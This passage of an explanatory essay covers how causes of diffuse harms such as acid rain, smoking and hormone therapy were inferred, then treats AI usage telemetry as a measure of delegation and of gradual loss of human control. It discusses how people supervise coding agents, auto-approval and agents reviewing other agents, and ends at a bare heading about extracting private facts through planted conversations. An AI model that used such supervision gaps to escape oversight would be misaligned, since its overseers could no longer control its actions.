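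The explanation also did not fit the evidence from Norway, where grazing had increased in the area with the most strongly acidified waters. Norwegian hilltop lakes had become more acidic too, even though almost no surrounding land drains into them.

Rosenqvist was right that land use can change a lake's acidity. *Water chemistry during the Holocene* (Rosén et al., 2011) describes diatom evidence that early farming and forest grazing raised the pH of many lakes in southern Sweden 1,000 to 2,000 years ago. A lake's pH just before industrialization was therefore not always its natural pH. But land use could not explain why so many lakes in such different surroundings became acidic during the industrial period.

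### Would lower emissions mean less acid rain?

The source-receptor table assumes that if a country halves its emissions, the sulphur it sends everywhere else will also halve. In the early 1980s, British and American opponents of quick action questioned this assumption. Both countries had large coal-burning power stations, and their neighbours wanted them to install expensive equipment to cut emissions.

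The objection had a sound chemical basis. Sulphur dioxide turns into sulphuric acid by reacting with oxidants such as hydrogen peroxide, and the air may not contain enough oxidant to convert all the sulphur dioxide. Suppose a cloud contains 100 units of sulphur dioxide but only enough oxidant to convert 40. If emissions fall by half, the cloud contains 50 units and still converts 40, so the rain is as acidic as before.

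But the unconverted gas either reaches the ground as gas or turns into acid farther downwind. A shortage of oxidant can therefore change where the sulphur lands and in what form, but the total deposited across all places must still fall when emissions halve. In 1983 a committee of American scientists found no strong departure from proportionality between emissions and deposition in yearly averages over eastern North America. That regional finding left doubt about how deposition at any particular lake would respond.

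In 1985 a group of countries that did not include Britain or the United States agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. In 1990 Congress passed a law that required large cuts in American emissions. Eastern Europe's emissions dropped as its industry collapsed. Grennfelt and colleagues estimate that sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by at least 80% in Europe since their peak around 1980–1990, and that they fell by about 80% in the United States and Canada between 1980 and 2015.

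Sulphate in the rain at Hubbard Brook fell along with American emissions, and Driscoll and Fakharaei report that it is approaching the levels found in remote areas. The average pH rose from 4.2 in 1964–65 to 5.1 in 2016–17, so acidity fell by about 87%. The later measurements also provided the baseline that the early record had lacked, by showing what the rain was like with much less pollution.

Sulphate and emissions of sulphur dioxide both declined for decades, so the match between them is weak evidence on its own. Nitrate provides a better test because it began to fall only in the early 2000s, when emissions of nitrogen oxides did, whereas sulphate had been falling since the 1960s. A change in the weather or the collectors would not easily explain both dates.

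The objectors were partly right about shorter distances. In Britain, close to the sources, sulphate in rain declined more slowly than emissions, while sulphur dioxide in the air declined faster. These differences were much too small to make the cuts pointless.

### Lakes, fish and forests since the cuts

Soil has recovered much more slowly than rain. For decades, acid washed calcium and magnesium out of the soil and released aluminium, which is toxic to fish. At Hubbard Brook, the soil may have lost more than half of its available calcium over about 70 years, and the breakdown of rock replaces it slowly. Some soils also stored sulphate from earlier pollution and are still releasing it into streams.

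Fish have returned to some lakes, but their numbers can overstate the recovery. *The legacy from the 50 years of acid rain research* describes Lake Saudlandsvatn in Norway, which researchers have used as an example of recovery. Its brown trout population still lacked older fish, because they died after spawning in water that was barely good enough. In 2017, 15% of the wild salmon anglers caught in Norway came from rivers treated with lime to neutralise the acid.

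The evidence of harm to forests was more mixed from the start. A large Norwegian programme in the 1970s found serious effects on fish but no significant evidence of effects on forests. German warnings in 1980 led to often exaggerated news stories about dying forests across Europe, and researchers found it hard to show that acid was the only cause. The evidence is stronger in the north-eastern United States, where acid mist removed calcium from the needles of red spruce and made them vulnerable to frost. The spruce have grown much better since the rain became less acidic, though warmer weather has probably helped. Sugar maples do not appear to be recovering.

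### Monitoring budgets in 2025 and 2026

The American rain network began in 1978 and still has more than 200 sites (Forney, 2026, *This National Program Asks*). Volunteers and staff collect the samples every Tuesday. In Europe, a 1984 protocol commits countries to paying for EMEP's centres. No such agreement covers the programmes that track effects on lakes and forests, and Grennfelt and colleagues found that these programmes lacked the money to standardise their methods properly.

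American funding is less certain. For 2026, the administration asked to cut the EPA's budget by more than half, to $4.2 billion, and to end its Atmospheric Protection Program, according to AGU, an association of earth scientists (AGU, 2025). Congress gave the agency $8.8 billion instead. For 2027, the administration again asked for $4.2 billion and the House proposed $7.0 billion (AGU, 2026). These totals do not show how much the acid rain networks would receive. The proposed 2027 budget would also cut the US Geological Survey, which runs some of the rain collectors, by 37%, according to Eos.

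New York's Adirondack lake-monitoring programme began with 17 lakes in 1982 and grew to 58. The EPA stopped paying for the programme's laboratory work at the end of September 2024. Matson's *Adirondack Watershed Institute, partners explore support options as EPA cuts funding* quotes the agency as having "no expectation of deposition increasing in the future". A state agency promised to keep paying for the fieldwork until December 2027.

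Monitoring has purposes beyond detecting acid rain, and the EPA's reasoning doesn't account for them. The lakes are still recovering, and in NHPR's *This federal program helps track America's ecosystems. Trump's budget would gut it* (2025), the ecologist Jill Baron said that without long-term monitoring nobody can see whether the measures worked. She began monitoring in the Rocky Mountains to look for acid rain and found excess nitrogen instead.

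State money also sustains a record of cloud water at Whiteface Mountain in the Adirondacks, one of the few eastern sites that still measure it. Researchers there are concerned about new talk of investing in coal, the University at Albany's *State Funding Keeps Decades of Whiteface Mountain Field Station Research Data Flowing* reports.

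## How cause was inferred without experiments, and how the cases compare

Researchers studying acid rain could not acidify a random half of Europe's lakes and keep the rest clean for comparison. As with most diffuse harms, they had to infer the cause from exposures that had already happened. Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's partner in the British smoking studies, described his approach to such problems in *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965), a lecture to specialists in occupational medicine.

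### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill started from an association too clear to be due to chance, and asked what to consider before concluding that one thing causes the other. The practical question, for him, was whether changing the exposure would change how often people fell ill. He suggested nine "viewpoints":

| Viewpoint | Question | Example from the lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the outcome among the exposed? | Chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer about 200 times as often as workers without special exposure to tar or oil |
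| Consistency | Have different people found the association in different places and ways? | 29 case-control studies and 7 cohort studies linked smoking to lung cancer |
| Specificity | Does the association involve only certain people and diseases? | Nickel refiners had extra cancers of the lung and nose, but not of other organs |
| Temporality | Which came first? | A diet may lead to a disease, or early disease may change the diet |
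| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more of the outcome? | Lung cancer deaths rise with the number of cigarettes smoked |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | A nineteenth-century essayist ridiculed the idea that lice spread typhus, which they do |
| Coherence | Does a causal explanation fit other facts about the disease? | Smoking and lung cancer had both increased over the previous generation |
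| Experiment | Does the outcome become rarer when the exposure stops? | A factory reduces the dust in a workshop |
| Analogy | Has something similar caused similar harm? | After thalidomide, weaker evidence against another drug in pregnancy might be enough |

Hill warned that none of his nine considerations could prove or disprove a cause, and that none was strictly required. He offered them to help people decide whether anything else explained the facts equally well.

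He accepted the case against the nickel refinery in South Wales, although nobody had found a similar refinery to study or identified the harmful substance. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses between 1929 and 1938. At national rates, about one death from lung cancer and a fraction of one from nasal sinus cancer would have been expected. Deaths from other causes, including other cancers, were close to the expected numbers, whereas poverty or heavy drinking would probably have raised those too. All the extra cancers were among men who worked in the chemical processes.

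### Why a checklist does not work

Later researchers often treated the viewpoints as a checklist. *Dietary Glycemic Index and Load and the Risk of Type 2 Diabetes*, for example, gives an association one point for each viewpoint it satisfies and rates confidence in causation as high if the total is seven to nine.

A single confounder can make an association look causal in several ways. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of Down syndrome, which is more common among later-born children because their mothers tend to be older. Suppose, with invented figures, that the syndrome affects 1 in 1,000 babies of younger mothers and 5 in 1,000 babies of older ones. If 10% of first babies, 20% of second, 35% of third and 50% of fourth have older mothers, the rates are 1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0 per 1,000. The association is fairly strong and has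 a smooth gradient, and researchers would find it wherever later-born children tend to have older mothers. But birth order has no effect, as comparing mothers of the same age would show.

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) also concluded that a dose-response pattern can easily come from confounding. Agreement between studies adds little confidence if they all have the same bias. In place of specificity, the paper recommends looking for an outcome that the confounder affects but the suspected cause does not. In its simplified example, heavy drinking appears to cause tuberculosis, but overcrowded housing might explain the link. Overcrowding also spreads head lice, which alcohol does not cause. If drinkers still have more lice after the researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed.

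Temporality is an exception, because a cause has to come before its effect. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* attributes this exception to Hill, but he made no exceptions in his lecture.

A better use of the viewpoints is to find predictions on which two explanations disagree. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute over why women who took oestrogen after the menopause had more cancer of the lining of the womb. Two critics suggested that oestrogen merely caused bleeding, which sent women to doctors who found cancers that already existed. If so, women who had taken oestrogen only briefly should have had the highest risk, because such bleeding tends to start soon after women begin taking oestrogen. But the association with recent use was just as strong among long-term users, so early detection could explain only a small fraction of the cancers.

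In *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, Phillips and Goodman (2004) wrote that they knew of no study that had checked whether conclusions based on the criteria are right more often. They also think readers have neglected the end of the lecture, where Hill argued that the evidence needed for action depends on the consequences of being wrong, and they add that doing nothing is also a decision. Hill would have replaced a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence, for example, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes.

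### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control assigns the exposure almost at random, so groups with different exposures should be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured.

In his lecture, Hill recalled the physician John Snow's study of the London cholera epidemic of 1854. There were 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by a company whose water was grossly polluted, and 5 per 10,000 houses supplied by a rival whose water was free of sewage. The two companies' pipes ran along many of the same streets, so neighbours with similar incomes and housing drank different water. This made the comparison much stronger than one between a rich district and a poor one.

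Researchers can sometimes make a comparison fairer by excluding some people. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a study of whether losing a spouse or child in a car crash causes lasting depression. Drivers who cause crashes may have had psychological problems beforehand, so the study included only crashes for which the driver was not responsible. Four to seven years later, 31% of the bereaved reported persistent low mood, compared with 10% of similar people who had not lost anyone. The interval for the difference was wide, from 6 to 41 percentage points. Confounding is a less likely explanation here than in most studies of grief, because being hit by another driver is largely a matter of chance.

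### Removing the exposure

The nickel refinery also allowed a before-and-after comparison. It changed its process in 1923, before anyone had recognised a hazard. By the 1950s, no man who had joined after that year had developed nasal cancer, and these men had no excess of lung cancer. The most recent recruits are weak evidence, because their cancers might not have had time to appear. The men who joined in the mid-1920s are better evidence, because about 30 years had passed since they started.

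This kind of comparison can mislead if something else changes at the same time, as the use of lead solder did while lead was disappearing from petrol. The rain at Hubbard Brook allowed a better test because two pollutants in it declined at different times, each as its own emissions fell.

### Genetic variants

A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene, and chance largely decides which. If a variant of the gene raises people's exposure, researchers can compare people with and without that variant almost as if a trial had randomly assigned them. They call this method Mendelian randomisation.

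Suppose a variant raises the level of some substance in the blood by 10 units, and people with the variant have 5% more heart attacks. If the variant affects the heart only through that substance, each extra unit raises the risk by about 0.5%.

It is hard to guarantee that a genetic variant affects a disease only through the exposure being studied. Zhang and Small cite a 2012 study of variants on chromosome 15 that affect how people smoke and also seem to affect lung cancer directly. Someone who used these variants to estimate the harm from smoking would count the direct effect as part of that harm.

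These variants are also a real example of the kind of gene Fisher had proposed. But at a given level of smoking, having two copies instead of none multiplied the odds of lung cancer by only 1.7. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, the variants would produce a relative risk of about 1.7, not 9. Part of the 1.7 may come from smoking itself, if people with the variants take in more smoke from each cigarette.

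Genetic variants can help only when the harm is to living things whose genes influence their exposure, so they could not have helped explain why a lake had become acidic.

### The E-value

Cornfield had worked out how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved a more general limit that applies to any confounder or combination of confounders. Let u be how many times as common the confounder is among the exposed as among the unexposed, and d how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. Confounding can then multiply the relative risk by at most

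B = (u × d) / (u + d − 1)

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, used this to define the E-value. It is the smallest value that u and d, if equal, could have and still explain the whole association. Replacing both with E, and B with the observed relative risk RR, gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR. The solution is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a relative risk of 9, the E-value is 9 + √72, or about 17.5, the figure given earlier for Fisher's gene. If u or d were lower, the other would have to be higher.

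VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. In an American study that matched 36,975 smokers with similar non-smokers, the relative risk was 9.17, with a 95% interval from 5.04 to 18.28. The E-value for 5.04 is about 9.6, which is still very high.

Smokers die of heart disease at about 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers. The E-value for that association is only 2.8, so differences in diet, exercise and income might together explain it. Smoking does cause heart disease, however, so an association with a low E-value can still be causal, but researchers need other evidence to rule out confounding.

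The calculation is easy to misuse. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) discusses a study in which smoking might have explained a relative risk of 1.41. The analysts had used 1.32 for d, the ratio between smokers' and non-smokers' risks in the whole sample. The formula requires the largest such ratio within either the exposed or the unexposed group, which was 14.8. Using 14.8 raises B from 1.14 to 1.92, which is above 1.41, so the limit no longer rules out smoking as the explanation.

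A large apparent effect can also be false. Zhang and Small recount a 1976 comparison by Ewan Cameron and the chemist Linus Pauling, in which terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 210 days, compared with about 50 days for similar patients who did not take it. Randomised trials later found no benefit. Doctors had apparently declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill at a much earlier stage of the disease, and the comparison had not adjusted for this. An E-value does not show whether a study has left out a factor this important.

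Even a rough check for unmeasured confounding is better than the usual practice of not discussing it. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) cites a review in which 52 of 69 papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding.

### How cohort studies misjudged hormone therapy

In the 1980s and 1990s, many studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after the menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that combined these studies. The relative risk of heart disease was 0.70 for women taking oestrogen alone and 0.66 for women taking oestrogen with a progestin, a second hormone. American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992.

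The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined hormones or a placebo. In 2002, after about five years, it reported that women on hormones had 1.29 times the rate of heart disease (95% interval 1.02 to 1.63) and 1.41 times the rate of stroke. The trial had stopped early because the harm appeared to outweigh the benefits.

The earlier finding had looked consistent and precise. For oestrogen alone, the 95% interval ran only from 0.65 to 0.75. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for bias, and women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and better off. The E-value formula uses the inverse of relative risks below 1, so a relative risk of 0.66 becomes 1.52, which gives an E-value of about 2.4. Fairly ordinary confounding could therefore have produced the apparent protection.

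Another problem was that the studies compared periods when women were taking hormones with periods when they were not, which does not match any trial of starting treatment, according to *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*. Suppose 1,000 women start taking hormones and ten have a heart attack in the first year. A study that recruits current users at the end of that year will miss those ten. This may have mattered, because an earlier trial in women who already had heart disease found more heart attacks in the first year of treatment, according to *Hormone replacement therapy and cardiovascular risk in postmenopausal women*.

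A later explanation is that the effect depends on when treatment begins. Most women in the trial started long after the menopause, whereas women in ordinary practice usually start around it. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives the trial's relative risks of heart disease as 0.89 for women less than 10 years past the menopause, 1.22 for 10 to 19 years and 1.71 for 20 or more. These are subgroups of one trial, so the pattern is less certain than the overall result, but it suggests that the cohort studies and the trial reached different results partly because they studied different women.

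The trial also tested only one combination of oral hormones. In a separate part of the trial, oestrogen alone did not significantly increase heart disease (*Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*). In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration removed its most prominent warning from hormone products. A long-term study presented a year later found no increase in heart attacks, strokes or deaths among women aged 45 to 59 (Swain, 2026, *Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk*). Warnings about heart disease still appear elsewhere on the labels of three oestrogen patches, which the agency revised in October 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches*).

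### The eight cases side by side

| Case | What people measured | Source of the baseline | Did the record begin before anyone suspected the harm? | Who paid | Who held the data | What settled the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London smog | Registered deaths | Earlier weeks and years | Yes | Government | General Register Office | Timing, and a much smaller rise in less smoky towns |
| Smoking | Deaths by smoking habit | Non-smokers | Deaths yes, habits no | Public research funds and a cancer charity | Researchers | High relative risk, dose-response and lower risk after quitting |
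| Lead | Lead in ice, teeth and blood; children's IQ | Old ice and skeletons; less exposed children | No, but ice and bone had preserved evidence | At first mainly industry, later mostly governments | An industry-funded laboratory, then independent researchers | Isotopes for the source; cohorts and animal experiments for the harm |
| DDT and eggshells | Shell weight and size, DDE | Shells from before 1947 | Yes | Collectors and museums, then research funders | Collectors, museums and researchers | Feeding experiments that matched wild birds |
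| Carbon dioxide | Share of air in ppm | Air in Antarctic ice | No, but before most of the harm | Mainly the US government | Scripps and NOAA | Carbon accounts, isotopes and oxygen |
| CFCs | Share of air in ppt | Zero, as there was no natural source | Yes | Lovelock, with help from a research council | Lovelock; DuPont for production | The amount in the air matched the amount released |
| Ozone hole | Ozone in Dobson units | Earlier readings at Halley | Yes | British and American governments | British Antarctic Survey and NASA | The 1987 flights |
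| Acid rain | pH and sulphate | Fossil diatoms for lakes; later, cleaner rain | Yes | Mainly governments | National laboratories, later EMEP | Diatoms, wind models and the response to lower emissions |

Eggshell thinning is the only case in which researchers could expose close relatives of the affected animals to the suspected cause and compare the results directly with findings in the wild. In the other cases, researchers relied on several weaker kinds of evidence, chosen so that a single mistake was unlikely to affect them all.

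In five cases, the record began before anyone suspected the harm. This made it harder for researchers' expectations to influence the early data, and the record often supplied a baseline. But because nobody had designed these records to detect the harm, they could have serious gaps. The rain network started after the rain had become acidic, and the British Antarctic Survey considered ending the Halley measurements just as the ozone was disappearing.

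Industry funding did the most damage in the case of lead, where one company-funded laboratory dominated the research for decades and few outsiders could check what it considered a normal lead level. But DuPont's estimate of CFC releases was useful, because Lovelock had separately measured CFCs in the air and the two figures could be compared.

### Agreed units and chosen definitions

The cases differ most in whether the thing measured is a physical quantity or an outcome that someone has to define. Keeling's critics could question his instruments, his choice of air or his reference gases, but they agreed on what one part per million meant. A second laboratory could settle much of the argument by measuring the same air. Calibration also settled much of the argument over ozone, where the British team could run an old instrument beside a new one.

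Estimates of deaths from the London smog ranged from under 4,000 to 12,000. People used the same death registers but chose different baselines and end dates, so a better instrument would not have resolved the dispute. Intelligence is even harder to measure, because test makers choose which tasks to include and researchers have to justify the measure as well as apply it. A definition can also change while its unit stays the same, as when American officials repeatedly lowered the blood lead level they called excessive.

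Outcomes that depend on a definition can still give reliable answers. Hardly anyone disputes what counts as a death, and Doll and Hill could define a smoker before they compared the groups. Problems arise when people choose the definition after seeing the data, or change it partway through the record without using the old and new versions side by side for a time.

Measurements in an agreed unit also do not show whether anything is wrong. Lovelock measured CFC-11 accurately and thought it harmless. Researchers who recorded carbon dioxide, CFCs and sulphate were measuring the suspected cause, so they needed separate evidence of damage. When they measured the damage instead, using registered deaths or eggshells, they had to look for the cause.

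### The harms missing from the table

All eight harms are in the table because someone eventually measured them, so nobody can use them to estimate how many diffuse harms remain unknown or how long detection usually takes. A harm that began in 1950 and needs 150 years of data to detect, for example, cannot be in the table yet. The table also favours harms that left traces in ice, mud, museum collections or official registers.

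Success stories also leave out false alarms. Zhang and Small describe a 1987 study in which pregnant women who drank a moderate amount of caffeine had 2.3 times the risk of having a baby with low birth weight (confidence interval 1.1 to 5.2). The researchers had adjusted for smoking, alcohol and other factors. But the E-value for the lower limit is only about 1.4, and a later trial that gave some coffee drinkers decaffeinated coffee found no effect on birth weight.

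Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. Hill had suggested that restricting a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence would do no great damage. Phillips and Goodman note the irony that Bendectin, a popular drug of this kind, left the market and later regained its reputation. In the meantime, women who wanted the drug went without it.

False alarms can outnumber real discoveries even when each study is fairly good. Suppose researchers test 1,000 suspected harms, of which 50 are real. If they detect 80% of the real ones and wrongly report 5% of the rest, they will announce 40 real harms and about 48 false ones. A second round of independent studies with the same error rates would confirm 32 of the real harms and only two or three of the false ones. The second round would not remove a bias shared by all the studies, like the one in the hormone studies. Researchers would also have no reason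 to retest the ten real harms the first round missed.

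## AI usage records as a measure of delegated work

A gradual loss of human control over AI would leave no trace in ice or museum specimens, but companies that run AI products automatically record how people use them. These records, called usage telemetry, can show when people delegate a task to an AI system instead of working through it together. A rise in delegation might be an early sign of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe, although people can delegate a task without losing control of it.

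Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, has published figures on delegation that go back to January 2025.

### How Clio turns conversations into statistics

People tell Claude about their illnesses, finances and employers, and they have far too many conversations for anyone to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built so that AI models read the conversations and analysts see only the overall patterns. It works in five stages:

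1. A model extracts features from each conversation, such as the task and the language, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio turns each description of a task into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and groups the conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
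5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

For example, requests to correct a spreadsheet formula might form one group and requests for a wedding speech another. If only three people had asked about the water supply of a small village, Clio would drop that group, because even a general summary might identify them. To measure delegation, analysts have Claude classify how each user worked with it, then count the results.

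Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But real conversations may be messier than synthetic ones, and recognising a topic is easier than judging whether someone delegated a task.

### Directive conversations in 2025

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, divides conversations into five types. Two count as automated. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user hands over the task but comes back with corrections. The other three types count as collaborative. In these, the user works on a task with Claude, asks it to explain something, or asks for comments on their own work.

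Anthropic (2026) gives figures for its chat service, Claude.ai, that imply the following shares:

| Date | Directive | All automated | All collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

More than half of the rise in directive conversations seen in August had disappeared by November, so people may not have been learning to hand over whole tasks as quickly as it had seemed. The rise was also larger than the change in delegation. Feedback loops, in which people hand over a task and then send corrections, fell from 14% to 10% of conversations between January and August, so about a third of the increase could have come from people who were already handing over tasks and now sent fewer corrections.

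The November figures come from a million conversations, so sampling error is only about 0.1 percentage points. Natural variability is a bigger problem, because each row of the table covers a single week. Anthropic later began sampling every day and found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. Three separate weeks cannot show how much the directive share normally moves from month to month.

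The August peak is unlikely to be due only to school holidays, because the shift back to collaboration came mainly from people working on tasks jointly with Claude, and less from people asking for explanations.

Between August and November, Anthropic also replaced its classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had found earlier that such changes usually have modest effects. But they could still produce a false trend if, for example, 30% of conversations were really directive in both months. If the old model correctly labelled 90% of these and wrongly labelled 10% of the others as directive, the measured share would be 34%. If the new model correctly labelled 85% and wrongly labelled 5%, the share would be 29%, a drop of five points with no change in behaviour. Anthropic could check for this by running both models on the same conversations, as Shanklin ran two spectrophotometers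 side by side at Halley.

Businesses appear to delegate more than Claude.ai users do. Many connect their own software to Claude, and 64% of the requests that arrive this way are directive. However, Anthropic sees each of these requests with only one reply and cannot tell whether it belonged to a longer exchange, so part of the difference may come from how the requests are recorded.

### How long agents work and how people supervise them

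An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined agents in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers. It measured "turns", which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The researchers looked for change among the longest ones. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

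The slight decline does not necessarily mean that anyone delegated less, because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose one turn in 1,000 lasts more than 45 minutes. If new users double the number of turns but start no long ones, only one turn in 2,000 will last that long, and the measure will fall even though the original users behave as before. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of delegation because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

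Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 sessions did it more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong.

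This is plausible, but there are two reasons for caution. First, if experienced users' turns were on average twice as long as those of less experienced users, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per hour than interrupting 5% of the shorter ones. Second, the figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

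A cohort study that followed the same people from their first session would show how much each of them changed. A random sample of sessions is less useful for this. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions per person.

The February study also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built. Claude classified 73% of them as involving a person in some way and only 0.8% as irreversible. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%).

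The researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand. When Claude judged that no person was involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes judged that a person was involved when none was, which makes the 73% figure too high. However, Anthropic cannot see what happens inside its customers' systems. If an agent writes an email that a manager has to approve before it goes out, the action would look unsupervised in Anthropic's records. Such cases would make the figure too low, and Anthropic cannot estimate by how much.

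In June 2026 Anthropic published ratings of how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in Anthropic's chat service and Cowork, another of its products. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when they wanted the same kind of output. When the output was a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Among conversations that used the same family of models, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points, so product design seems to affect how much people delegate.

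Nobody can check a rating of 3.5 the way a second laboratory can check a reading in parts per million. The February study rated the autonomy of single actions on a different scale, from 1 to 10, and there is no way to convert between the two. Autonomy also differs from automation. When a user asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French, the task is fully automated but leaves Claude little to decide.

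More delegation does not necessarily mean people are losing skills, either. The June report linked the records of about 9,700 users to their survey answers, and those who delegated more said they were learning about as much as the others. But people may not notice their own skills fading, and Anthropic acknowledges that the survey cannot rule this out.

### Six hours of agent work per employee hour

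Anthropic's staff are among the heaviest users of Claude. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This figure counts only agents that employees were directing interactively. It leaves out groups of fully autonomous agents, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article on the study.

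Sources differ on when agents overtook people. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives March 2026, while *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Guardian report, gives May. The March date is based on a count of autonomous and interactive agents together, so the May date may be based on only one kind.

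Comparing agent hours between companies also requires knowing whether each one counts the time agents spend waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting. If the six agent hours per employee hour exclude waiting, the sessions were open for about 30 hours per employee hour, but if they include it, agents were active for 1.2 hours.

The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, explains that the calculation assumes 0.75 words per token (the unit of text that a model processes) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The results for one week of output were:

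| Department | Hours to read a week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

For non-technical staff as a whole, reading it all would take half the working week. An engineer would need 424 hours a week to read about 6.4 million words, but a week has only 168 hours.

These figures show that people cannot supervise the agents by reading everything, but they may still check the work in other ways. Programmers can test code without reading every line, and much of what an agent writes along the way may not matter. Employees have also built tools to monitor agents, and some have one agent review another's output, which saves people's attention but also delegates part of the supervision.

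Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny describes the 22% as a share of employees' time. Sessions vary in length, and people also work outside them, so 22% of sessions could represent a very different amount of work from 22% of time.

In an earlier Anthropic study, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. This need not conflict with the later count of agent hours, because an agent can work for hours on a task that someone is still supervising.

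Anthropic's workforce is a poor guide to other workplaces because the company makes Claude and encourages its use. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they do not represent employers in general either.

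### One company's records

All these figures depend on who chooses to use Claude. If the people who delegate most moved to a competitor, Anthropic would record a fall in delegation even if everyone was delegating more. Its main chat figures also exclude business accounts.

Comparing usage records from several companies would help check the delegation figures, as having two programmes on Mauna Loa did for carbon dioxide measurements. Anthropic notes that its data and research by Microsoft both show people in poorer countries using AI more for schoolwork and people in richer countries using it more for leisure. That agreement is about the purpose of use, so it does not verify the delegation figures. To compare delegation, companies would need to use the same categories and test their classifiers on the same conversations, much as stations calibrate their instruments with shared reference gases.

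Outsiders can collect some records without Anthropic's help, because Claude Code can send telemetry to the customer. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, combined such telemetry with data from GitHub, where programmers store code, to study how long agents work between human inputs. But this data set is proprietary too, so other researchers cannot easily check it.

Anthropic decides what to count and what to publish, and it has a stake in the results. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that the company benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian in October questioned the motives behind the workforce study and its framing. The study appeared shortly before an expected stock market listing. But Anthropic also benefits from appearing safe, which gives it a reason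 to emphasise human supervision. Its stake in the results therefore does not show in which direction a given figure might be wrong.

Anthropic seems candid about its data. It published the fall in directive conversations as well as the rise, described the weaknesses of its agent study at length, and releases data that others can analyse. But as with Kehoe's data on lead, outsiders cannot easily check the measurements. Researchers who receive Anthropic's totals cannot compare them with the original conversations, mainly because these are private.

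### Extracting private facts with planted conversations

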